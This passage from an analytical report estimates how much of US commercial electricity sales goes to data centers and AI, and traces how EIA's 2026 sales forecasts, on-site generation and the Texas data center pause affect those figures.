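A data center with a 500-megawatt plant running at 80% of capacity would generate an average of 400 megawatts, or about 3.5 BkWh over 8,760 hours. If the site opened at the start of 2026 and EIA recorded no sale, the omission would equal 6.5% of the 54 BkWh rise in commercial sales. If the site had bought the same electricity from a utility, the rise would have been 57.5 BkWh.

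A plant that started on July 1 would lower 2026 sales by only half as much as one that ran all year. A plant that ran at the same level throughout 2025 and 2026 would lower sales by 3.5 BkWh in each year but would not affect growth. The amount missing from sales growth therefore depends on how much average operating capacity increased between the two years.

The counts suggest about 2 gigawatts in the first half of 2026 and then a rise to about 5 gigawatts by the end of the year. If the rise was steady, the average for the year is about 2.75 gigawatts. The 2025 average is less certain but was probably between 0.5 and 1.5 gigawatts, since xAI was still adding turbines and Crusoe had not finished its plant in Abilene.

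Average operating capacity would then have grown by 1.25 to 2.25 gigawatts. On-site plants often include spare generators, so a reasonable range for their output is 50% to 80% of capacity. These assumptions give an increase of roughly 5 to 16 BkWh, with a midpoint of about 10 BkWh.

If none of this electricity appears as a sale, commercial sales leave out growth equal to 10% to 29% of the 54 BkWh increase. The omission is a larger share of data centers' own growth, because other commercial customers account for part of the 54 BkWh. The amount could be smaller if companies such as Williams report their sales, or if some of the plants that Cleanview added after June were already running in 2025. It could be larger if the trackers have not yet found other plants like Novva's. EIA (2026) told Senator Elizabeth Warren in April that its pilot surveys of data centers would cover on-site generation.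 The survey results could eventually replace estimates like this one.

The omission is likely to matter more in 2027. If the 4.9 gigawatts now in operation ran at 80% of capacity all year, they would generate about 34 BkWh, or 15 BkWh more than the average capacity in 2026 would at the same rate. That increase requires no new plants and equals about a third of the roughly 44 BkWh that commercial sales would gain in 2027 at EIA's forecast growth rate. Any of the 15.8 gigawatts under construction that started up during the year would add to the increase.

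## How much of commercial sales goes to data centers

Data centers still buy most of their electricity, and sellers probably report most of it as commercial sales. Because the sales forms don't list data centers separately, researchers estimate the amount indirectly by modeling the equipment in commercial buildings, counting the servers that manufacturers ship, or comparing states. The most detailed national estimate implies that data centers used about 234 BkWh in 2025, equal to 16% of commercial sales. Other estimates for 2025 range from roughly 165 to 313 BkWh.

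### Servers in EIA's building model

EIA's own estimate comes from the model behind its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), which presents 11 projections of US energy use through 2050, each with different assumptions. For this edition, EIA updated the part of the model that simulates electricity use in commercial buildings to separate data center servers from other commercial computing.

EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) estimates that servers alone used 7% of commercial electricity in 2025. Seven percent of the 1,503 BkWh in commercial sales is about 105 BkWh, equivalent to a constant load of 12 GW. Because the 7% is rounded, the estimate could be anywhere from 98 to 113 BkWh. The model places some of these servers in standalone data centers and the rest in server rooms inside other commercial buildings.

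The 7% leaves out the electricity that cools the servers, so the share for whole data centers is higher. EIA assumes that cooling uses up to 2.9 times as much energy in data center space as in other commercial space.

All of EIA's cases put data centers' share at 7% in 2025. This agreement is weak evidence that the figure is accurate, because the cases differ mainly in their assumptions about later years. By 2050, data centers use between 446 and 818 billion kWh, depending on the case, or 22% to 33% of electricity use in commercial buildings. EIA does not consider any case a prediction, and it warns readers not to treat its baseline as the most likely one.

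### Berkeley Lab's count of servers

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a research center funded by the Department of Energy, starts its estimate from equipment shipments instead of buildings. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that data centers used 176 BkWh in 2023. That would be 12.5% of the year's 1,408 BkWh of commercial sales if sellers had reported all of it as commercial. The lab's summary, *Berkeley Lab Report Evaluates Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers*, compares this with 58 BkWh in 2014 and a projected 325 to 580 BkWh in 2028.

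The lab updated its estimates in June 2026. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) first calculates the number of servers in operation from market research on how many servers manufacturers ship each year and an assumed average lifetime. That lifetime is five years for servers with AI accelerators, the specialized chips that do most AI computing. In 2024, 30.9 million servers were in operation, of which 4.2 million had accelerators.

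The next step is to estimate how much power each type of server draws on average:

Average power = (power when working × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

Utilization is how heavily a server works over the year, as a fraction of its maximum. Suppose an AI server draws 8 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle. At 20% utilization, it averages 3.2 kilowatts. At 80%, which the lab assumes for servers that train AI models, it averages 6.8 kilowatts.

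Finally, the researchers add storage and networking equipment and multiply the result by a factor for cooling and power losses. They estimate that this factor was 1.145 in 2024 for buildings that house AI equipment. The server in the example would use about 28,000 kilowatthours a year at 20% utilization, or 32,000 with its share of cooling and power losses.

The update puts data center electricity at 192 billion kWh in 2024. Smith and colleagues give growth rates of 14% for 2024, 22% for 2025 and 29% for 2026. The table's figures for other years come from applying these rates to the 2024 figure.

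| | Data centers (BkWh) | Commercial sales (BkWh) | Data centers as a share of sales (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 168 (calculated) | 1,408 | 12% |
| 2024 | 192 | 1,451 (calculated) | 13% |
| 2025 | 234 (calculated) | 1,503 | 16% |
| 2026 | 302 (calculated) | 1,557 (forecast) | 19% |

The lab's new estimate for 2023 is about 8 BkWh lower than the original, mainly because its data now show fewer shipments of graphics chips and it changed its assumptions about AI servers that answer users' requests. The lab's main projection is 464 BkWh for 2028, near the middle of the earlier range, and 649 BkWh for 2030, with a range of 521 to 843 BkWh.

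The lab treats 2024 as the last historical year because its main shipment data end in the third quarter of 2025. Its 2025 estimate is therefore partly a projection, and its 2026 estimate is entirely one.

Some of the assumptions have little measured data behind them. The lab once assumed that AI servers answering users' requests ran at 40% utilization. After talking to industry experts, it now assumes a much lower rate that reaches 20% only in 2030. Some experts thought idle power could reach 50% of a server's maximum rating in AI data centers, but a hardware architect at a chip manufacturer supported the lab's figure of 20%. If idle power and utilization were both 30% in 2030, the projection for that year would rise by more than a fifth.

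The lab also assigns all shipments of custom AI chips, such as Google's, to the United States, which probably makes the estimate too high. The shipment data give only a worldwide total for these chips, and Google also offers its chips in data centers in Taiwan and the Netherlands.

### Why the estimates differ

EIA's 105 BkWh covers only servers, while Berkeley Lab's 234 BkWh covers whole facilities. Smith and colleagues estimate that in 2024 cooling and power equipment used 31% of data center electricity, networking used 4.5%, and servers and storage used the remaining 64.5%. If servers used at most 64.5% in 2025, EIA's figure implies that whole data centers used at least 163 BkWh. If storage used about 5% of data center electricity, that minimum rises to roughly 175 BkWh.

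After the adjustment, EIA's estimate is still 25% to 30% below Berkeley Lab's for the same year, so the difference in scope explains only part of the gap. EIA's estimate is closer to the lab's figure for 2023, so its model may use older information about servers.

EPRI, a research institute that works closely with electric utilities, estimated that data centers used 4% of US electricity in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). EPRI raised this to roughly 4.5% in its February 2026 update, as reported in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. In 2025, 4.5% of total consumption was about 190 BkWh.

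In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard-led team identified 403 hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, that operated between May 2024 and April 2025, and estimated each site's electricity use from its power capacity. The total in the published version is about 82 BkWh a year, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon's electricity use* (2026).

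That figure is a lower bound because it leaves out smaller data centers and any large ones the team could not verify. Hyperscale sites and colocation centers, where many companies rent space, held 74% of servers in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. The rest were in places such as company server rooms.

The highest estimate is that US data centers used nearly 313 BkWh in 2025, a third more than Berkeley Lab's estimate. It comes from an industry report cited by Canary Media. The difference could be due to different assumptions about servers, or to cryptocurrency mines if the report counted them.

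| Estimate | Period | Coverage | BkWh | Share of commercial sales (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidi and colleagues | 2024–25 | 403 hyperscale sites | 82 | 6% |
| EIA | 2025 | Servers only | 105 (calculated) | 7% |
| EIA, adjusted | 2025 | Whole data centers | 163–175 (calculated) | 11–12% |
| EPRI | early 2026 | Whole data centers | 190 (calculated) | 13% |
| Smith and colleagues | 2025 | Whole data centers | 234 (calculated) | 16% |
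| Canary Media | 2025 | Data centers | 313 | 21% |

Berkeley Lab's estimate leaves out cryptocurrency mining. Adding EIA's upper estimate for mining, about 88 BkWh, to the lab's original estimate of 176 BkWh for 2023 would bring the total for all large-scale computing to 264 BkWh, or 19% of commercial sales that year.

The table also counts all data center electricity as commercial sales. Some data centers generate their own power or have industrial accounts, and a server room inside a factory normally shares the factory's industrial meter, so the true share of commercial sales is somewhat lower than each estimate implies. A reasonable range for 2025 is 12% to 16%, based on the Berkeley Lab and EPRI estimates, which both cover whole data centers and use recent information.

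### What state sales show

State-level sales give some evidence of data center demand that does not depend on assumptions about servers. In its 2024 article, EIA found that commercial sales in the ten states with the most growth rose by 42 BkWh, or 10%, between 2019 and 2023. Virginia and Texas accounted for 27 BkWh of that increase. Sales in the other forty states fell by 28 BkWh, or 3%, and sales in large states such as New York, Illinois and California grew little or declined.

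If sales in the ten leading states had also fallen by 3%, they would have dropped by about 13 BkWh, so actual sales were about 55 BkWh higher than they would have been under the trend elsewhere. Data centers do not explain all of that difference. The ten fastest-growing states in any period will show above-average growth, with or without data centers. Some of these states also gained residents and businesses, and Texas has many cryptocurrency mines.

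EIA's later revision added about 33 BkWh to national growth for the period. If all of that increase were in the forty other states, their sales would have risen by 5 BkWh instead of falling by 28 BkWh. Growth may therefore have been less concentrated in the top ten states than it appeared in 2024.

North Dakota is a more convincing case, because weather and new shops could not plausibly explain its 37% increase. But some of the computing facilities behind it may be cryptocurrency mines.

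Utilities' records are even better evidence, because a utility knows how much electricity each account buys. Dominion Energy estimated that data centers bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025, according to Fortune. EPRI put the statewide share at 25% in early 2026. The Harvard-led team's 142 Virginia sites account for only 15.5% of the state's sales in 2024, which suggests the team's count misses a large part of the industry.

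Newer figures show similar growth outside Virginia:

- **Oregon:** data centers used about 3% of the state's electricity in 2015 and about 23% in 2025. An analysis for the state by the consulting firm ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia linked them to about 96% of the growth in electricity sales from 2020 to 2025.
- **Ohio:** commercial sales averaged 4.7 BkWh a month in the year to November 2025, more than either residential or industrial sales. API's *The commercial sector is now the largest electricity consumer in Ohio* attributes the change to data centers. API is the trade association of the oil and gas industry, which supplies fuel to many power plants.
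- **Iowa:** the hyperscale sites in the Harvard-led study used the equivalent of 13.1% of the state's electricity sales in 2024.

The evidence from Oregon is stronger than the evidence from Ohio because the Oregon analysts estimated data center use separately. API uses the total for all commercial customers, so its figures are consistent with the data center explanation but can't confirm it.

Together, the state figures make it very likely that data centers caused most of the growth where they cluster. But a national total can't be calculated from these figures, because in a state with flat sales, new data centers could be using more electricity while offices and shops use less. Weather can also hide growth. Commercial sales fell between 2022 and 2023 in a few of the ten leading states because the summer was mild.

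### How much of recent growth comes from data centers

Berkeley Lab's estimates can be compared with the annual growth in commercial sales.

| | Growth in data center use (BkWh, calculated) | Growth in commercial sales (BkWh) | Data center growth as a share of sales growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 24 | 43 | 55% |
| 2025 | 42 | 52 | 81% |
| 2026 | 68 | 54 (forecast) | 126% |

The last row cannot be a literal share. Data centers could add 68 BkWh to commercial sales only if all other commercial customers bought 14 BkWh less, even though a hot summer increased their use of air conditioning.

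One way to check these numbers is to work backward from sales, starting with the effect of weather. In 2024, commercial customers bought about 60 BkWh more in the third quarter than in a typical winter quarter, probably mostly for cooling. EIA expects 10.4% more cooling degree days in 2026, which would add about 6 BkWh in the third quarter and perhaps 7 BkWh over the year. The summer of 2025 was milder than that of 2024, so weather probably lowered 2025 sales by about 4 BkWh.

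Even a small increase in floor space can noticeably raise commercial electricity sales. Commercial customers other than data centers bought about 1,270 BkWh in 2025, so 1% more floor space with the same electricity use per square foot would add about 13 BkWh. Better lighting and equipment can offset this. Despite the growth of data centers, EIA does not expect commercial buildings to exceed their 2003 record of 14.9 kilowatthours per square foot until 2031 or 2032, so other commercial buildings have probably become more efficient.

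Vehicle charging is a much smaller factor. A million electric cars that each travel 12,000 miles a year at 0.3 kilowatthours per mile use 3.6 BkWh a year. Most drivers charge at home, which counts as residential use. If a fifth of the charging happened at commercial stations, each additional million cars would add about 0.7 BkWh to annual commercial sales.

Electric heating could add to sales as building owners replace gas furnaces. It probably contributed little to growth in 2026, because the winter months were mild.

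Subtracting 7 BkWh for weather leaves about 47 BkWh of growth in 2026. If other commercial use grew between 0% and 1% for reasons unrelated to weather, data centers account for 34 to 47 BkWh, or roughly 65% to 85% of the total increase. The same method gives 43 to 56 BkWh for 2025, which is consistent with Berkeley Lab's estimate of 42 BkWh if other use grew slightly more than 1%.

For 2026, the lab's 68 BkWh is well above this range. On-site generation could explain about 10 BkWh of the difference, and the next annual sales survey might account for another 10. The two methods would then nearly agree, but only if ordinary commercial use had not grown at all. More likely, the lab's 2026 projection is somewhat high, because its method counts servers as running once they ship, and some may still be waiting for a building or a grid connection.

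Data centers therefore probably account for about two thirds to four fifths of the growth in commercial sales since 2024. In September, EIA also attributed 2% growth in total US electricity use to data centers and manufacturing (Walton, 2026, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*).

### How much of data center electricity is for AI

Besides running AI, data centers store files, stream video, process payments and host company software. Few operators disclose how much electricity they use, let alone how much goes to AI.

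One way to estimate AI's electricity use is to multiply the electricity used per request by the number of requests. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), an advocacy group's argument for mandatory reporting, notes that estimates for one request to a language model range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, so the highest estimate gives a total more than 12 times the lowest. This method also leaves out the electricity that companies use to train models.

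Counting AI servers gives a narrower range, but the category is inexact. A company can use the same accelerators to run a chatbot or to choose which advertisements people see. Some AI programs also run on ordinary processors. AI and other computing may share a building's cooling system, so someone has to decide how to divide the electricity it uses between them.

EPRI estimated in 2024 that AI used 10% to 20% of data center electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service. Berkeley Lab's server count supports the upper end of that range. The lab estimates that servers with custom AI chips drew an average of 950 watts in 2024. If all 4.2 million accelerated servers averaged one kilowatt, they used about 37 BkWh. With cooling and power losses, the total would be about 42 BkWh, or 22% of the 192 BkWh that data centers used that year.

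AI's share has almost certainly risen since then, because Smith and colleagues attribute the growth in data centers' electricity use mainly to accelerated servers. If AI accounted for 80% to 90% of the 42 BkWh increase in data centers' use in 2025, it used 76 to 80 BkWh that year, or about a third of data center electricity and 5% of commercial sales.

Under the same assumption, AI uses 130 to 141 BkWh in 2026 with the lab's projected growth, or 103 to 122 BkWh with the lower growth estimated from sales. AI's share of commercial sales in 2026 is therefore probably between 7% and 9%. These estimates are rough because they depend on an assumed average power and an assumed share of growth, but they are consistent with the lab's projection that AI servers will use 55% of data center electricity in 2030, before counting their cooling.

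Training appears to be the smaller part of AI's electricity use. Smith and colleagues assume, based on market research, that training accounted for about 35% of AI server power in 2024 and will fall to roughly 20% by 2030. The rest is inference, or running finished models to answer requests.

### EIA's attempt to measure data centers directly

EIA contacted 50 data centers for an early pilot study published in 2021 and received nine responses, according to the Congressional Research Service.

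EIA (2026) began a larger attempt on March 25, 2026, with three pilot studies. It identified 196 companies that operate data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area. EIA used online questionnaires in the two states and in-person interviews in the third region. It asked each company about at least one data center in the region.

EIA described the questions in an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren. They cover:

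- annual electricity use and on-site generation
- the type of data center, its floor area and the year of construction
- servers and cooling systems
- the ratio of the building's total energy use to that of its computing equipment

Answers to these questions would replace some of the assumptions in the national estimates. For example, the ratio of total to computing energy would show how much energy for cooling to add to EIA's server estimate. However, to reduce the work involved, EIA gave each company only some of the questions, so it may have few answers on any one topic.

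The pilots cannot produce a national total either. They are voluntary and cover only a fraction of the country's data centers, according to *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Companies can also meet the request by reporting on a single site. EIA does not consider the results official statistics, though it may use them in research reports.

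EIA asked for responses by May and planned a second round of pilots in at least three more states. It expected to finish both rounds by September 30 and then develop a mandatory national survey. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no published results from the pilots as of late November.

On November 27, EIA proposed the national survey. The new Form EIA-872 would go to data centers whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least one megawatt. EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking about nine hours on average. It plans to conduct the first survey in 2027 and ask about 2026, so the results could show whether data centers used close to 302 BkWh that year.

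The proposed survey covers separate buildings and clearly defined parts of buildings, along with their cooling and backup power equipment, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). It also covers campuses where several buildings share power and cooling. The one-megawatt threshold would exclude many small server rooms that Berkeley Lab includes, so the survey's total should be somewhat lower than the lab's even if both are accurate.

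The survey still needs federal approval, and EIA is accepting public comments until January 26, 2027. EIA's notice does not specify whether companies would have to respond, according to Voltgrid News, although the agency told Warren in April that it planned a mandatory survey. More than 80% of the facilities in the 2021 pilot did not respond, which suggests that whether the survey is mandatory matters a great deal.

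Congress may also change the sales forms. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) reports that Congress has approved the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a law to speed up energy and infrastructure projects. The act would require EIA to add computing sites to Form EIA-861, according to 商傳媒. If utilities reported sales to these sites separately, EIA could calculate most of the data center share from the same form that produces the commercial total. Utilities would still have to identify which customers are data centers.

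## How EIA forecasts commercial sales, and how the 2026 figure changed

EIA predicts commercial sales from weather, the economy and past sales, and its analysts can adjust the result for things those inputs miss. It has no results from a national data center survey to use. Its forecast for 2026 rose from 1,492 BkWh in April 2025 to 1,557 BkWh in November 2026. About 17 BkWh of that increase comes from a higher figure for 2024, the last full year of data when EIA made the first forecast. The other 48 BkWh comes from faster growth after 2024.

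### The forecasting model

EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook Retail Electricity Sales Module* (2023) describes the method as of January 2023, and EIA may have changed parts of it since. The model makes a separate monthly forecast for each of the nine census divisions, the groups of states the Census Bureau uses for its statistics. It treats Alaska and Hawaii separately from the rest of the Pacific division. EIA adds the regional forecasts to get the national figure.

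Each regional forecast comes from a linear regression, an equation that multiplies every input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. EIA estimates the weights from past months. The commercial equation has six inputs:

- the price of electricity for commercial customers
- the consumer price index
- disposable personal income
- cooling degree days
- heating degree days, the equivalent measure for cold weather
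- private sector employment

EIA lists these inputs without giving the weights. In outline, the equation is:

Commercial sales per day = constant + weighted sum of the six inputs + seasonal effect + (weight × earlier sales) + analysts' adjustment

Some regional equations leave out the seasonal effect, and a few leave out earlier sales. EIA forecasts sales per day so that the length of the month doesn't matter.

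Weather has a statistically significant effect on commercial sales in every region, and employment does in most, but price usually does not. EIA leaves out the number of commercial customers because reclassification makes the count jump from year to year.

EIA needs forecasts of the equation's inputs. It gets past and expected temperatures from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and weights each state's degree days by its current population. To forecast economic growth, it enters its energy price forecasts into a commercial model of the US economy, now owned by S&P Global. In EIA's October 2026 edition, the model projected growth of 2.1% in 2026 and 2.6% in 2027.

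None of the six inputs measures computing. In 2023 EIA named cooling, heating, ventilation and lighting as the main uses of commercial electricity and mentioned computers only as office equipment. Employment is a poor proxy for computing because a data center can use as much electricity as a small city while employing relatively few people.

Earlier sales help the forecast account for a new data center only after it opens, and then only in part. Suppose the weight on the previous month's sales is 0.5, and a new site uses 0.024 BkWh a day, a constant load of one gigawatt. If the site opens in June, the equation adds 0.012 BkWh a day to the July forecast, half of what the site will use.

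### How analysts add expected data center load

EIA's analysts can correct for this with "add factors", amounts they add by hand to an equation's output. In the example above, they could add the missing 0.012 BkWh a day for July. For a site that has not opened yet, they would have to add the full 0.024 BkWh a day, which would raise summer commercial sales in West South Central (the census division of Texas, Oklahoma, Arkansas and Louisiana) by about 3%.

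EIA gives long power outages and extreme weather as examples of when analysts use add factors, but does not mention data centers. However, EIA's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026) explains that the February 2026 forecast of electricity load (all the electricity a grid has to supply, including losses) reflected the latest forecasts from two grid operators. They are the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of Texas, and PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois.

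Those forecasts most likely enter the sales figures through add factors, though EIA has not published the size of its adjustments. PJM's territory overlaps four census divisions, and load includes every type of customer, so analysts have to judge which region and sector each increase belongs to.

### How much of 2026 was known by November

The November forecast used reported sales for January through August. September and October were over, but EIA had no sales reports for them. For such months, the model uses EEI's weekly figures on electricity output, which track total sales closely even though EEI's regions differ from the census divisions. The figures do not divide electricity by type of customer, so a rise in output could come from households or data centers. Only November and December were still entirely in the future.

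The eight reported months make up about two thirds of the year's commercial sales. A 2% error in EIA's estimate for the other four months would change the 2026 total by about 10 BkWh. The latest annual survey changed the 2025 total by about the same amount, so revisions to past months could affect the 2026 total as much as errors in the remaining forecast.

### Successive forecasts for 2026

The table separates EIA's growth forecast from the 2025 figure it started with. Some figures come from news reports, including Reuters (2026) and the Arizona Daily Star. The second row comes from the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities.

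| Edition | 2025 sales (BkWh) | 2026 forecast (BkWh) | Growth in 2026 (BkWh, calculated) | Growth rate (calculated unless noted) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1,467 | 1,492 | 25 | 1.7% | EIA |
| Mid-2025 | 1,474 (calculated) | 1,540 | 66 | 4.5% (EIA) | American Public Power Association |
| January 13, 2026 | 1,486 | 1,522 | 36 | 2.4% | DiSavino |
| February 10 | 1,486 | 1,520 | 34 | 2.3% | Reuters |
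| April 7 | 1,493 | 1,528 | 35 | 2.3% | DiSavino |
| May 12 | 1,493 | 1,527 | 34 | 2.2% (EIA) | DiSavino |
| June 9 | 1,493 | 1,547 | 54 | 3.6% | DiSavino |
| July 7 | 1,493 | 1,550 | 57 | 3.8% | DiSavino |
| August 11 | 1,493 | 1,545 | 52 | 3.5% | EIA |
| September 9 | 1,493 | 1,542 | 49 | 3.3% (EIA) | Arizona Daily Star |
| October 6 | 1,493 (inferred) | about 1,549 (calculated) | 55 | 3.7% (EIA) | Enerdata |
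| November 10 | 1,503 | 1,557 | 54 | 3.6% | 吳 |

The American Public Power Association did not name the edition that forecast 1,540 BkWh, but that edition most likely came out between May and October 2025. The association's figures imply 2024 sales of about 1,431 BkWh, close to the 1,434 in the April 2025 edition and well below the current 1,451. EIA had therefore probably not yet added the results of the 2024 annual survey, which would have been ready around the end of August 2025. The edition also can't be November's, which forecast total sales growth of 2.4% in 2025 and 2.6% in 2026, compared with 2.2% and 2.4% in the edition the association cited.

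Between that edition and January 2026, EIA raised the 2025 figure by 12 BkWh but lowered the 2026 forecast by 18 BkWh, so expected growth fell from 66 to 36 BkWh. Much of the change seems to have come late in 2025. In December, EIA expected power sector generation to grow by only 1.7% in 2026, and in January it expected total consumption to grow by 1.4%.

The largest increase during 2026 came in June, when EIA raised the commercial forecast by 20 BkWh without changing the 2025 figure. Weather probably had little to do with it, because a hotter forecast would have raised the residential forecast too. EIA instead cut the residential forecast by 12 BkWh in the same edition and raised the industrial forecast by 13 BkWh. New sales data or a higher estimate of demand from large customers would fit this pattern better.

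Later data supported the change. By August, EIA put commercial sales for the first half of 2026 24 BkWh above those for the first half of 2025. In May it had expected an increase of 34 BkWh for the entire year.

The 2026 forecast rose from about 1,549 BkWh in October to 1,557 in November because EIA raised its 2025 figure from 1,493 to 1,503, following the annual survey. The older figure matches the 2.9% growth for 2025 that Enerdata reported from the October edition. Expected growth in 2026 barely changed, so the higher forecast was not a sign that EIA expected more new data centers.

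The forecast for 2026 rose by 35 BkWh from January to November. About half of that came from the higher 2025 figure and half from faster growth in 2026. The hot summer explains some of the faster growth, but probably less than 7 BkWh of it.

### The growth rate in the May forecast

Reports on the May forecast appear to disagree about growth. Facilities Dive, a trade publication, gave EIA's growth rate as 2.2% and 2026 sales as about 1,530 BkWh. But an increase to 1,530 from the 2025 figure in DiSavino's report, 1,493, would be 2.5%. Even with the more exact 2026 forecast in that report, 1,527, growth would be 2.3%.

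Rounding explains the difference, so EIA need not have used a different 2025 figure. Its August table lists 2025 sales as 1,493.5 BkWh, which had probably not changed since May. The May forecast for 2026 could be anywhere from 1,526.5 to 1,527.5 BkWh before rounding. If it was 1,526.8, for example, growth was 2.23%, which rounds to 2.2%.

### Growth by region

EIA expected West South Central to add more to commercial sales growth than any other region, even after it learned of the Texas pause. The table compares EIA's early forecast for 2026 with the one in its August 2026 edition. The growth columns also come from the August edition. EIA completed that edition before it cut its sales forecast for West South Central.

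| Census division | 2026 forecast, April 2025 (BkWh) | 2026 forecast, August 2026 (BkWh) | Growth in 2026 (BkWh, calculated) | Growth in 2027 (BkWh, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West South Central | 236.3 | 253.8 | 16.5 | 33.0 |
| South Atlantic | 365.8 | 375.1 | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| East North Central | 187.0 | 199.2 | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| Mountain | 116.0 | 120.2 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| West North Central | 115.0 | 118.8 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
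| Middle Atlantic | 152.9 | 152.8 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Pacific, with Alaska and Hawaii | 176.1 | 180.4 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| East South Central | 94.1 | 94.9 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| New England | 48.8 | 49.9 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

West South Central accounts for 32% of the growth in commercial sales in 2026 and 52% in 2027. The South Atlantic, which includes Virginia, comes second in both years. EIA had raised its 2026 forecast for East North Central, which includes Ohio and Illinois, by 12 BkWh since April 2025. Sales in New England and East South Central hardly grow.

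These differences make the national forecast for 2027 unusually sensitive to events in one state. A 10% error in West South Central's commercial sales would change the national total by 29 BkWh, compared with 5 BkWh for the same error in New England.

### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, the governor of Texas announced a pause on new data center development while the state gathered information about projects under review. EIA finished its August forecast three days later and cut expected growth in Texas electricity load in 2027 from 14% to 6%, which lowers its forecast of 2027 load by about 7%.

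EIA does not seem to have carried the full cut into its August sales forecast, which still had total sales in West South Central growing by 8.4% in 2027. With load growth of 6% in Texas, sales in the region's other three states would have had to grow much faster than in Texas to reach that figure. EIA's forecast for national consumption in 2027 also fell by only 8 BkWh from July to August.

The larger cut came in September, when EIA lowered its forecast of 2027 sales in West South Central from 829 to 790 BkWh, a drop equal to a constant load of about 4.5 GW. It lowered the region's 2026 forecast by only about 4 BkWh, because data centers already connected to the grid can keep running and the projects on hold would have used most of their electricity later.

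Even after the cut, EIA expected West South Central to account for nearly 20% of the national growth in total sales in 2026 and nearly 40% in 2027, more than any other region. In the August tables, those shares were about 26% and 53%.

The September edition implies commercial sales of about 1,584 BkWh in 2027, 25 BkWh less than the August edition did. It also lowers the forecast for industrial sales by about 19 BkWh. EIA gave no reason for the industrial cut, but it may have expected some of the paused Texas projects to have industrial accounts. If so, the commercial cut alone understates how much the pause changed the forecast.

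Demand at existing sites kept growing despite the pause. DiGangi (2026) reported on September 8, in *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs*, that the grid's weekly average peak load had been above the previous record, set in 2023, for six weeks in a row. Those weeks began in late July, before the announcement. Hot weather and customers already connected could account for all of the increase, so the records are weak evidence of how the pause affects new projects.

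EIA described the pause in September as a halt to connecting new data centers to the grid during a regulatory audit. That leaves open whether developers can continue with sites that generate their own power. If they can, the pause could lower commercial sales by more than it lowers data centers' electricity use.

The pause was still in effect when EIA completed its September forecast on September 3. In October, EIA expected national commercial sales to grow by 2.8% in 2027, almost the same as the 2.7% it forecast in September, so it had not restored the growth it removed. In its November discussion of electricity, EIA does not mention the pause among its reasons for slower growth in 2027.

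### EIA's high-demand scenario

In March 2026, EIA examined what would happen if data centers increased demand faster than expected. It started from the February forecast, in which US load grows by 1.9% in 2026 and 2.5% in 2027. Growth averages 10% a year in ERCOT and 3% in PJM.

EIA raised growth rates by 50% in regions with significant data center development, so a region expected to grow by 10% would grow by 15%. For other regions, it added one percentage point to the growth rate. EIA assumed that companies could not build additional power plants in time, so existing plants would have to run more. It also raised the price of natural gas for power plants by about $0.50 per million British thermal units to reflect higher demand.

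Most of the additional electricity comes from gas:

| Change from 2025 to 2027 | February forecast | High-demand scenario |
|---|---|---|
| US gas generation | +29 BkWh (+1.7%) | +123 BkWh (+7.3%) |
| Gas generation in ERCOT | +68 BkWh | +105 BkWh |
| US coal generation | −68 BkWh (−9.3%) | −37 BkWh (−5.0%) |

In 2027, gas and coal plants together generate about 125 BkWh more than in the February forecast, equal to a constant load of 14 GW. Coal supplies more than half of the additional generation in the Mid-Atlantic, Midwest and Southeast, where coal plants have spare capacity.

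The effect on wholesale prices, which power companies pay before delivery costs, is small in most of the country. Outside Texas, the average 2027 price rises by $2.10 from $48 per megawatthour. In ERCOT, the Texas grid, it rises by $37, or 79%. ERCOT has few connections to neighboring grids, so it can import little electricity when demand is high. The sharpest increases come in late summer, when demand peaks and wind power is usually at its lowest, so ERCOT has to use its most expensive plants.

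National demand in 2026 has come close to this scenario. Applying either of EIA's assumptions to the national growth rate of 1.9% gives growth of about 2.9%. In November, EIA expected power sector generation, which closely tracks load, to grow by 2.7%. The hot summer accounts for part of that growth, so the 2.7% figure does not mean data centers grew 50% faster than expected.

For 2027, however, EIA now expects generation to grow by only 1.2%, about half the load growth in its February forecast. Over the two years combined, growth is 3.9% in the November forecast, 4.4% in the February forecast and between 6% and 7% in the high-demand scenario.

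EIA did not publish a low-demand scenario alongside the high one. The analysis shows how power plants and prices would respond to a particular increase in demand, but not how likely that increase is. Five months later, the largest change to EIA's Texas forecast was downward.

### Past accuracy on commercial sales

Every EIA forecast of commercial sales growth in 2025 was too low. In June 2024, EIA expected sales to rise by 1% in 2025, even though it had just raised its consumption forecasts to account for data centers, according to the consulting firm RBN Energy. It raised the growth forecast to 2.3% in April 2025 and 3.0% in mid-2025, and the current figure is 3.6%. The summer of 2025 was milder than the one before, so weather does not explain the error.

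Some of the difference comes from later revisions to 2025 sales. A forecast of 3.6% made in early 2025 would have looked wrong for more than a year.

EIA's forecast for 2024 in the same June 2024 edition was much more accurate. EIA expected commercial sales to grow by 3% that year, and they grew by about 3.1%. But some months of 2024 had already been reported when EIA made that forecast.

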